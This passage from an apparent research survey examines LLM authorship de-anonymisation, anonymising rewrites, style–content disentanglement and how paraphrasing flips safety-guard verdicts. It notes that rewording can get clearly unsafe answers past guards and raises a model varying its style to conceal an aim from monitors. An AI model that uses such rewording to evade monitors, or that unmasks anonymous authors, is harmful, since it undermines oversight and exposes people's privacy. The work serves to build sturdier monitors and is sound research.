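Some of the habits that the models cite are stylistic, such as Claude putting spaces around its dashes and GPT models leaving out the comma before "and" in a list. Others concern content, such as Gemini's tendency to invent named sources in news articles and GPT models' tendency to point out gaps in the evidence. Habits this persistent might limit how freely a model could vary its style to conceal an aim, but Desai and colleagues did not ask the models to disguise themselves.

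Naming a person is harder because there are so many possible answers. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The identities of the 3,342 reviewers have never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 48.8% and Argon for 37.7%. On new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right account 31% of the time and Opus 5.5 17%.

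The models are much better at identifying people whose writing they have probably read in training. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified 2% of comments by users with no other activity in that forum over the previous year, but 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts there. Desai and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they gave each model a name or username on its own and asked it to rate how familiar it was, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Opus 5.5 on Reddit, the rating predicted which accounts the model could identify, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of recent posts.

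Longer reasoning helps a model identify authors mostly when it knows them a little, rather than well or not at all. When Fable 5.2 went from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on accounts it knew a little, but stayed near 90% on those it knew well. Identifying an author therefore still requires samples of their writing, but these are now in the model's training data, and people who have published a lot have supplied them without meaning to.

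A model's confidence also indicates which answers to trust. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when its reported confidence was at least 25%. Someone trying to unmask authors could ignore guesses below that threshold.

Familiarity with a user also seems to help a model imitate them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. Opus 5.5 was familiar with 166 of the accounts and had identified them from real comments. It recognised the target in at least one of its own imitations for 45% of these accounts, and for none of the accounts that it was not familiar with and had not identified. This is a weaker test than Zeng and Nini's because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, and it might have recognised users by their favourite subjects rather than their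 style.

### What survives a rewrite

Desai and colleagues then tested rewriting as a defence. They asked Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. Argon rewrote every text twice, and Opus 5.5 and Argon tried to identify each text's author from the rewrites. The table gives the percentage of texts whose author they identified, averaged over the two rewrites. Ranges cover both models, and the last column uses their midpoints.

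| Texts | Model naming the author | Before | After | Share of accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both | 40.7–41.2 | 14.9–15.6 | 37% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 10.4 | 62% |
| Public peer reviews | Both | 20.8–23.5 | 14.8–15.2 | 68% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0 | 6.9 | 69% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6 | 15.8 | 85% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 90% |

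Six researchers, including four of the study's authors, contributed the 398 private reviews from their own files. Rewriting protected these reviewers best and paper authors least. It did little to hide well-known authors. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after.

Desai and colleagues attribute what remains to content. They did not test this by also removing the content from the rewritten texts, but their tests on the original texts support it. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of those that did not, and a faithful paraphrase would keep such citations. In explaining their ICML verdicts, the models tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier research when they were right, and a review's general layout when they were wrong. This evidence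 is weaker because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

A paper's topic alone does not fully explain how often a model can identify its author. For 34 recent papers that Pangram judged to be human-written, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a description of the topic and asked it to name two researchers working on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. The last increase could come from style, but it could also come from the additional content in the full text, such as methods and examples.

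The results for different kinds of text broadly fit this explanation. A research paper presents its authors' own project, which remains recognisable after rewriting. A peer review mostly discusses someone else's work, so identifying the reviewer may depend more on their phrasing. Public reviews fit less well, because author identification kept about two-thirds of its accuracy on them after rewriting.

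Authors are much harder to identify when a model seems to have produced the whole text. Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewer in only 1–4% of those 770. If these reviewers had a model supply the judgements as well as the wording, their reviews contained little of their own content to recognise. But they may also have been less well known, and Desai and colleagues could not see how they used AI.

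### What anonymising costs in meaning

Several new methods try to hide authors more thoroughly than a plain paraphrase does. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which a small language model reads five samples of a person's writing and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrites a text to suppress those features. This lowered an attributor's F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 66.5 to 26.0 on posts by ten bloggers and from 76.8 to 20.8 on short reviews by nine people.

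Khan and colleagues measured the cost in two ways. One was cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meaning and equals 1 for identical texts. The other gives extra weight to rare words, such as names and technical terms, because a summary can seem similar overall and still omit them:

D = Σ IDF(t) · P(t) · log [ P(t) / Q(t) ]

Here P(t) and Q(t) are the frequencies of word t in the original and the rewrite, and IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. A higher total means the rewrite has lost more information.

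The blog posts' similarity to the originals was 0.70 with the style description and 0.75 with a plain paraphrase, but the paraphrase lowered F1 only to 36.6. The rare-word measure was also worse with the description, at 48.8 compared with 41.1. When Khan and colleagues asked for a neutral style without describing the author's, F1 fell to 24.1, slightly lower than with the description, and similarity fell to 0.69. In both collections, the three approaches preserved less meaning the better they hid authors. Part of the protection may come from changing the content, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores can confuse changes in content with changes in style. In one of their examples, an article on "human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns", which hides the blogger's bluntness but also changes what the article was about.

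Methods that add random noise can hide authors almost completely, but they damage the text far more. The strictest one that Khan and colleagues tested lowered F1 to 7.1 on the blogs. It also garbled the text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words, from 41 to 8,770.

Khan and colleagues' attributor recovered some accuracy after retraining on rewritten text, as Zhai and colleagues' attributor did with older obfuscators. Its F1 on the reviews rose from 21 to 35, still well below the original 77, so the rewriting had permanently removed some evidence of authorship.

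Rewriting also hides an author less well when someone posts repeatedly under one name. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, split each user's posts into two sets and tested whether LUAR could match one set to the other among 250 users. With eight original Reddit posts per set, LUAR always ranked the right user in its top eight. Their method generates several versions of every post and picks a combination that makes a user's two sets look less like each other and more like other people's. With one Reddit post per set, the right user was then in the top eight 2.9% of the time, which is about chance. With 16 blog posts per set, the rate was 61%, compared with 84% and 94% for two methods that rewrite each post separately. Ma and colleagues caution that topics, events and preferences can survive rewriting,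 and that a collection of posts reveals more of these than any single post.

### What a paraphrase removes and leaves

A paraphrase replaces much of an author's punctuation, phrasing and tone with the rewriting model's own. It keeps most of the claims, subjects and references, which can be enough to identify someone whose work the reader knows.

A paraphrase can also remove something that matters. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, wanted to make student forum posts safe to share while keeping what researchers study in them. They reduced each post to bullet points for its content and a template for its structure. A model then rebuilt the post, using examples by other students with a similar style. This made authors harder to identify in all three collections, though in one of them, some methods that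 preserved less of the style hid authors better.

Li and colleagues then trained classifiers on the rewritten posts and tested them on real ones. When the language model worked from the bullet points alone, a classifier that predicts a post's subject scored only 1.9 points lower than one trained on the originals. The drop was 10.1 points for a classifier that predicts how confused a student is, because students show confusion largely through tone. When the language model also had the structure and the style examples, the drops were 0.1 and 0.3 points respectively. Removing style to protect an author, or to avoid misleading a monitor, can therefore also remove evidence about the writer's state of mind.

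## Whether style can be separated from content

The rewriting programs described so far replace a text's style without identifying which parts were style. Researchers have also tried to separate style from content directly. They train models to turn a text into a style representation, a vector that should be close to the vectors of other texts in a similar style, whatever those texts are about. If such a representation contained no content, defenders could use it to measure how much a monitor's verdicts depend on style.

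### Learning style from authors

Few text collections are labeled for style, but many websites record who wrote each post. Researchers therefore use authorship as a stand-in for style, assuming that one person's texts resemble each other in style more than they resemble other people's. They then use contrastive learning, which trains a model to move the vectors of texts by the same author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart.

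A common version works on three texts at a time: an anchor a, a positive p by the same author, and a negative n by someone else. With d for the distance between two vectors and m for a margin that the researchers choose, the triplet loss is:

loss = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

Suppose the positive is at distance 0.6 from the anchor, the negative is at 0.7, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1. The author's own text is already closer, but only by 0.1, which is less than the margin, so training continues to adjust the model. Once the distances reach 0.55 and 0.75, the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect. Without the margin, a model could also reach zero loss by giving every text the same vector, because all the distances would be zero.

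Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues used this kind of training for LUAR, one of the neural verifiers discussed earlier, in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021). Their loss compares each author's writing with that of many others at once and includes the triplet loss as a special case. The model turns up to 16 short texts by one author into a single vector of 512 numbers. To test it, they ranked a large set of authors by how close each one's writing was to a given sample.

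A model trained on Amazon reviews placed the right author in the top eight 83% of the time for other Amazon reviews, but only 24% of the time for Reddit comments. A model trained on a million Reddit users did much better on unfamiliar material, scoring 69% on Amazon reviews compared with 66% on Reddit comments. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the number of authors and partly to the wider range of topics on Reddit. They conclude that such models do not in general learn features of authorship that work everywhere.

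### When the model learns topics instead

People tend to write about the same things. If someone posts about football every week, a model can group that person's texts by recognising football, which lowers the loss just as recognising their style would.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much shared topics help a model match authors on Reddit. In their data, 56% of same-author pairs came from the same forum and 27% from the same conversation. For randomly chosen different-author pairs, the figures were about 1% and 0%. A model trained on such pairs distinguished same-author from different-author pairs with an AUROC of 0.79. When the different-author pairs came from the same conversation, so that a shared topic no longer indicated a shared author, the AUROC fell to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

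One remedy is to take the negative example, a text by a different person, from the same conversation as the anchor text during training. If both people are discussing the same phone, the model cannot tell their texts apart by topic. A model trained this way had an AUROC of 0.69 on pairs from the same conversation and 0.71 on random pairs.

The remedy could have created a new shortcut. Every negative now shares a conversation with its anchor, but only about a quarter of the positives do, so a model could learn to treat a shared topic as a sign of different authors. Wegmann and colleagues argue that this did not happen, because such a model would do much worse on random pairs. Some content can still distinguish authors within a conversation, however, regardless of style. If one message contains "my husband" and another contains "my wife", the same person is very unlikely to have written both.

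Wegmann and colleagues also designed a test, STEL-Or-Content, in which a model has to match an anchor sentence with one of two others. The correct one has the same style as the anchor but different content, and the other paraphrases the anchor in a different style. If the anchor is "gonna be late, sorry!!", for example, the right answer might be "cant find my keys lol" and the wrong one "I apologise, but I shall be late." The model succeeds only if style influences its vectors more than content does.

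| Source of the negatives in training | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| No training on authorship | 5% |
| Any other author | 24% |
| Another author in the same forum | 32% |
| Another author in the same conversation | 42% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so content still outweighed style more than half the time in the best model. That model was right 69% of the time on formality, but 24% on complexity, 4% on contractions and 3% on digits used in place of letters.

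The test is severe because the wrong answer can be almost a copy of the anchor, as when two versions of a sentence differ only in whether they use a contraction. Despite their low scores, the models did have some information about style. In an easier version, where content could not help or mislead, the model with no training on authorship was right 80% of the time and the trained ones about 71%. Controlling for topic mainly made style count for more relative to content.

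Training with better negatives still relies on the other half of the assumption, that each author has one style. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consistent yet Contextual* on 40,000 authors from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia. They grouped each author's texts into one or more clusters, choosing the number that best predicted texts they had held back. One cluster was enough for only 21% of authors, while 61% needed two to four and 18% needed five or more. The extra clusters could reflect topics, but they also improved prediction with two representations designed to ignore topic. If an author has both a formal style and a chatty one, training a model to represent all their texts similarly teaches it to overlook the difference between formal and chatty writing.

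### Synthetic pairs and separate encoders

Another approach is to generate the training texts instead of relying on authorship. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 features of style, such as contractions, the active voice and long words. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences that differ in that feature but otherwise mean nearly the same. In a triplet for the active voice, the anchor and the positive are both active but about different things, and the negative is a passive paraphrase of one of them. In half the triplets, the negative paraphrases the anchor. On these, the model can reduce the loss only by giving more weight to the feature than to the content. People who checked a sample agreed 92% of the time with GPT-4 about which sentence had the feature.

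Patel and colleagues trained one model only on these triplets and another on an equal mix of these and the Reddit triplets from Wegmann and colleagues. On the test that makes style compete with content, the two models averaged 31% and 29% over five features, compared with 22% for Wegmann and colleagues' model. That 22% is lower than the 42% above because Patel and colleagues added emoji and weighted each feature equally, while formality and complexity made up 89% of the original test. The gain came from narrow features. The synthetic-only model scored 22% on contractions, up from 2%, and 28% on digits for letters, up from 3%, but scores on formality and complexity hardly changed. Formality was still the only feature on which any of the models did better than chance.

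Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, instead gave style and content a network each. Their system, EAVAE, has one encoder that turns a document into a style vector and another that turns it into a content vector. A language model then has to rebuild the document from the two vectors together. It also has to judge from two style vectors whether their documents share an author, and from two content vectors whether the documents are on a similar topic, and to explain each judgement in words. In simplified form, training minimises:

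total loss = rebuilding error + βₛ·Kₛ + β_c·K_c + λ·judging error

Kₛ and K_c measure how far the style and content vectors depart from a standard bell-curve distribution, which limits how much information each can hold. The numbers βₛ, β_c and λ set the weight of each part. Rebuilding the document requires its content, but the content has its own vector, so the style vector does not have to carry it. The training pairs discourage topic information in the style vector, because they include documents by one author on different topics and documents by different authors on similar topics. No term in the formula penalises that information directly.

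Man and colleagues tested EAVAE by using it to find authors across five kinds of online writing, including game reviews, news and tutorials. EAVAE ranked the right author in the top eight 72% of the time, compared with 42% for LUAR and 16% for Wegmann and colleagues' model. These models also differ in size and training data, so a fairer comparison is with a version of EAVAE that used one encoder for both style and content, which scored 58%. The separate encoders therefore seem to add about 14 percentage points.

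No single test has complete results for all three approaches. The table gives results from Patel and colleagues and from Man and colleagues, with LUAR as an example of training that does not specifically control for content.

| | LUAR | Wegmann and colleagues | StyleDistance | EAVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of content | None | Negatives from the same conversation | Paraphrases that differ in one feature | Separate encoders and pairs chosen by topic |
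| Style matched over content, five features | 3% | 22% | 29–31% | Not measured |
| Right author in the top eight, five kinds of writing | 42% | 16% | Not measured | 72% |

LUAR is much better than Wegmann and colleagues' model at finding authors but much worse at prioritizing style over content, so success at finding authors is poor evidence that a model separates the two. Man and colleagues also used their style vector to detect machine-written text, but that test doesn't make style compete with content either. EAVAE may separate style from content better than StyleDistance, but these results don't show whether it does.

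Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, found that models they trained with LUAR's design recognise more than topics, although LUAR's 3% might suggest otherwise. They had a program paraphrase the texts that the models had to match to authors. They scored each model by the average of 1 divided by the right author's position in its ranking, so a perfect model would score 1. On Reddit, paraphrasing lowered the score from 0.263 to 0.026. The score for SBERT, a general-purpose representation of meaning, fell only from 0.043 to the same 0.026, so the authorship model's entire advantage over SBERT depended on the original wording. In another experiment, they hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs during training, nearly half of the text, and the models became only slightly worse at finding authors.

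Text length probably explains much of the difference between these results and the 3%. Wang and colleagues compared several comments or paragraphs at a time, so evidence of an author's habits could accumulate. The test that pits style against content uses single sentences, one of which nearly repeats the anchor. LUAR's vectors can contain a lot of information about style and still be close together for two versions of the same sentence.

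Imperfect style representations can also be useful on text written by models. *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* (Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning that Gemini and DeepSeek wrote out for the same problems. Style representations distinguished the two models, while representations of meaning overlapped. But the survey also finds that few style representations score well on tests of independence from content.

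### Why separation needs labels or assumptions

All of these methods rely on extra information, such as authors' names, conversation threads or paraphrases written for the purpose. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, no method can separate style from content using only a collection of texts.

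A simplified case shows why. Suppose that two hidden numbers determine every text, c for its content and s for its style. They are independent of each other, and each follows the standard bell curve. Now define two new numbers:

u = (c + s) / √2 and v = (c − s) / √2

These are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. Anyone who knows u and v can work out c and s, so u and v determine the text equally well. A learner that sees only texts cannot tell the two descriptions apart, because both produce the same texts with the same frequencies. But u and v each mix style with content. If c and s are both 1, then u is about 1.41 and v is 0. Changing only the style, so that s becomes −1, changes u to 0 and v to about 1.41. A method that settled on u and v would therefore fit the data perfectly without separating style from content.

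The bell curve makes the example easy to check, but Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many mixtures like this exist for any two or more independent factors that vary continuously.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of images, using six methods meant to separate factors such as an object's shape and position. The random starting point and the settings affected the separation more than the choice of method did, and without labels there seemed to be no way to pick out the models that had separated the factors well. The researchers found no evidence that better separation helped with later tasks, for example by reducing the number of examples needed to learn them. A more cleanly separated representation therefore won't necessarily improve a monitor.

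The theorem does not rule out methods that use labels or make suitable assumptions. Pairs of texts are especially useful. Suppose a learner receives two versions of each text with the same c but a different s. Both u and v change between versions, but their sum does not, because u + v = √2·c. The learner can recover the content by looking for what stays constant within pairs.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a general version of this. Style may even depend on content in their setting, as it does when people write more formally about work. They assume that the hidden factors are continuous, that no two settings of them produce the same observation, and that content is exactly the same within each pair. They tested the idea on simulated data and images.

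Text fits these assumptions only loosely. Words are discrete, and paraphrasing programs sometimes drop details. Because those details change between versions, a model trained on many such paraphrases would classify them as style. In this theory, content is whatever stays the same within each pair, so the people who make the pairs decide what counts as content, whether or not they intend to.

### Choices that are both style and content

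Researchers have no agreed definition of style, so they separate it from content in different ways. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin et al., 2022) describes two practices. One follows linguistics and treats meaning as content and features such as formality as style. The other is data-driven and can treat any difference between two collections of text as style, including sentiment. A monitor built on the second practice could treat the difference between praise and a complaint as style and ignore it.

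Some researchers doubt that style and content can be separated. Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020), in *Style versus Content*, concluded that style could not be usefully separated from content in the systems they tested for rewriting text in another style. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls the matter an open question and cites an earlier finding that many features thought to be independent of topic vary with it. Such findings partly reflect correlation between style and content. Pairs that present every text in both styles can remove this correlation, but they cannot separate style from content when a single choice changes both.

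A test from linguistics helps separate style from content. Two wordings have the same literal meaning if they are true in exactly the same situations. "The test didn't run" and "The test did not run" are true in the same situations, so the contraction is purely a matter of style.

Hedging usually affects content as well as style. If the bug is still there, "The patch fixes the bug" is false, but "The patch may fix the bug" could have been a fair statement. A hedge can also be a habit. Someone who often writes "I think" may be no less certain than someone who never does, and a reader would have to know the writer to tell. StyleDistance's list of 40 style features includes tense, grammatical person and a tone of certainty. "I deleted the logs" and "She deleted the logs" make different claims, so a monitor that ignored everything on the list could lose track of who did something, when they did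 it and how sure they were.

Requests are neither true nor false, so a better test for politeness is whether the same action would satisfy both the polite and the plain wording. Restarting the server satisfies both "Restart the server" and "Could you please restart the server?", so the politeness is a matter of style. "Could you restart the server if nobody is using it?" is also polite, but it adds a condition, and an agent that ignored the condition would do something the user had not asked for.

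Technical vocabulary can be a matter of style or of content. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" name the same condition, so replacing one with the other preserves the claim. Replacing "cardiac arrest" with "heart attack" to sound less technical changes the claim, because they are different conditions, although people often confuse them. Technical terms are also often narrower than the everyday words that replace them. Even an exact technical synonym may suggest that the writer has medical training, which is not part of the claim but could matter to someone judging why the writer made it.

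Irony is the hardest case for separating style from content. In "Great, the server is down again", the writer uses words of approval to complain. A plain version with the same intended content might begin "Annoyingly", but a person or program can write that version only after recognising the irony, which requires working out what the writer intended. A monitor meant to judge intent would therefore have to do so before the style could be removed. Patel and colleagues name sarcasm as a feature that makes style and content hard to distinguish, and Wang and colleagues suspect that such cases make complete separation impossible.

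### How much separation a monitor needs

Defenders can reply that they need a monitor whose verdict stays the same when the wording changes and the content does not. This doesn't require complete separation, such as a vector that holds only style or a decision on whether each ironic remark is style or content. The models that judged a text's ideas and its prose separately did so from a short prompt. Developers can also treat doubtful cases such as hedging as content, and require stable verdicts only across clear changes of style, such as punctuation, contractions and formality.

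An experiment with Bible translations supports this reply. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained classifiers to tell which of two English translations a passage came from. The translations differ in style, but a classifier can also learn which passages it saw in which translation. Liu and colleagues controlled this shortcut with a measure of overlap:

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

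H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C;S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. When α is 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so the content identifies the translation. When α is 1, every passage appears in both, so the content doesn't help. The table shows accuracy on test texts with the same overlap as the training texts, and on test texts where the content doesn't help. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

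| Overlap in training (α) | Same overlap in the test | Content no help in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier that scored highest on the ordinary test had learned almost nothing about style. Sharing the content across both translations removed the shortcut without any special architecture, and an overlap (α) of 0.8 worked as well as complete overlap. Liu and colleagues also tried to use a classifier's internal vectors to match passages in one translation to the same passages in the other. They succeeded more than 70% of the time when α was 0 and less than 10% of the time when it was 1, because the classifiers had discarded most of the content once it stopped being useful.

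A monitor has to do the reverse, keeping the content and discarding the style. The same reasoning suggests training it on harmful and harmless requests, each written in every style, so that style cannot predict the label. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and their evidence comes from one type of classifier and one book.

This approach also protects mainly against rewording that the developers thought to include. Patel and colleagues retrained their synthetic-only model without the features that the test measures, and its average score fell from 31% to 22%, while its score on contractions fell from 22% to zero. When they also left out related features, the average fell to 18%, which preserved about half of the original improvement over a model with no training on style. Balanced training data may therefore be enough to handle ordinary variety in how people write, but not to protect against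 someone who searches for a change of style that the data lacked.

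## Whether a monitor gives the same verdict when only the wording changes

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give a formal version of the requirement that rewording alone should not change a monitor's verdict. Let G(x) be the score that a guard model gives a text x, where scores of 0.5 and above mean "safe" and lower scores mean "unsafe". Then for every paraphrase x′ of x:

label(G(x′)) = label(G(x))

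The score can change as long as it stays on the same side of 0.5. A text that scores 0.52 can therefore fail the requirement after a much smaller change in score than a text that scores 0.98.

A guard that labels every text "safe" gives the same verdict however a text is worded, so researchers must also measure accuracy. Equal accuracy across wordings doesn't show that the verdicts are the same, however. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties. A model's accuracy on a dialect differed from its accuracy on the standard variety by only about 4 percentage points on average. But the models agreed with human ratings only 49% of the time, so they could have been wrong about different statements in each variety.

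### Counting flips

Flip rates avoid this problem by comparing verdicts on versions of the same text, but studies define them differently. Pinneri and Louizos count a text as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) compares one original with one rewording at a time. If each paraphrase has an independent 3% chance of changing the verdict, the flip rate for single pairs is 3%, but the rate under the first definition, with ten paraphrases per text, is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

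Guards also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to wording. A model that a company hosts can give different answers to identical inputs, and even an extra space slightly changes the tokens that a model receives. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore tested every guard with a placebo, a copy of the original request with a space added at the end and double spaces reduced to single ones. They then subtracted the placebo's effect:

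adjusted flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate after placebo

The table shows how many verdicts per 1,000 changed for two of the guards, averaged over six English rewordings. GLM 5.2 is a large general-purpose model, and ShieldAgent is a smaller model trained to judge agents' actions.

| | GLM 5.2 | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after rewording | 60 | 51 |
| Changed after placebo | 61 | 16 |
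| Difference | −1 | 35 |

Rewording changed no more of GLM 5.2's verdicts than the placebo, which only added a space. For ShieldAgent, about two-thirds of the flips from rewording were in excess of its placebo rate. Without the placebo, GLM 5.2 would seem more sensitive to rewording than ShieldAgent.

An adjusted flip rate still doesn't show which way the verdicts changed. A flip from "unsafe" to "safe" may let harm through or correct a false alarm, so researchers also need to report how recall and the false positive rate change.

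### Rewording the text that a guard judges

Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guard models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The guards rated the safety of answers that a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection for testing hate speech detectors. Qwen also reworded each answer several times and judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos discarded the rewordings that failed this check.

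The check that paraphrases kept their meaning was fairly weak. The judge was tested on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as the same meaning, the judge was right in 64% of the cases where it answered yes. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but the judge then found just 6.5% of the matching pairs. It probably did better on purpose-made paraphrases, most of which should keep the meaning, but some errors got through. For example, one published pair is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". The second sentence allows authorised people in, which is some justification for the rise in Llama Guard's score from 0.21 to 0.90.

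The table groups the original answers by score and shows the percentage in each band with at least one flip.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
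| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising because those scores are close to the threshold. Flips in the confidently unsafe band are more worrying, since rewording could get an answer past a guard that scored the original as clearly unsafe.

However, the confidently unsafe band seems to contain very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos give no counts, but the percentages match small fractions such as 5/14, 7/18 and 17/32. The confidently safe band must be far larger, because a flip rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 answers. If ShieldGemma 9B flipped on 7 of 18 answers, its true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The table is good evidence that guards often reverse confident "unsafe" verdicts, but not that one guard is more stable than another.

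A set of hand-written refusals gives similar evidence without relying on the automatic judge. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each wording an average score of at least 0.95 across prompts, but for one prompt it scored "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" 0.99 lower than the standard refusal, almost the full range of the scale.

### Training a guard to agree with itself

To reduce these flips, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all versions of an answer the same score. This needs no human labels. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, they calculated a target t and adjusted the guard to lower the average distance from it:

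loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

Training the guards towards the mean score across wordings biased them towards "safe". In an invented example, five wordings of the same answer score 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. The first three count as unsafe, but the two high scores raise the mean to 0.52, so training towards it would teach the guard to label all five safe. Some guards trained on means no longer put any answer in the confidently unsafe band. Training on means made verdicts flip less often, but it lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, by about one point on average. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

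Pinneri and Louizos's alternative depends on which way the scores lean. They first convert each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. They then measure the skew from the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, the values a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list:

skew = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

In the example, the quartiles are −1.39, −0.85 and 2.94, so the skew is about 0.75. A positive skew means a few wordings score much higher than the rest, so the method sets the target at the lower quartile. This is a score of 0.20 here, which keeps all five wordings on the unsafe side. When a few wordings score much lower than the rest, the method sets the target at the upper quartile, and when the scores are roughly symmetric, it sets the target slightly below the middle.

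The rule thus follows the majority of a guard's own scores. If the guard misjudges most wordings of a harmful answer, training will make it misjudge the rest too.

The next table shows results on ordinary paraphrases. The flip columns give the percentage of answers whose verdict flipped at least once, grouped by the original verdict.

| Guard | Flips from "unsafe", before → after | Flips from "safe", before → after | BeaverTails accuracy, before → after |
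|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

Every guard became less likely to reverse an "unsafe" verdict, and five of the six became slightly more accurate. But five also became more likely to reverse a "safe" verdict. Since "safe" answers were far more common, some guards may have reversed more verdicts overall.

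Pinneri and Louizos instead emphasise the average of the flip rates in the three score bands, which fell from 36% to 15%. That average gives the few confidently unsafe answers as much weight as the many confidently safe ones. The average can also fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, divides the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, so the answer moves from the confidently unsafe band to the ambiguous one but is still judged unsafe. Temperature scaling alone lowered ShieldGemma 2B's average from 35% to 1%.

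The benefits of consistency training carried over only partly to styles absent from training. Pinneri and Louizos tested this by having the answers rewritten in Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. The table gives flip rates, in per cent, before and after training.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3 → 37.0 | 84.2 → 74.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
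| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9 → 27.3 | 91.3 → 82.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0 → 16.7 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
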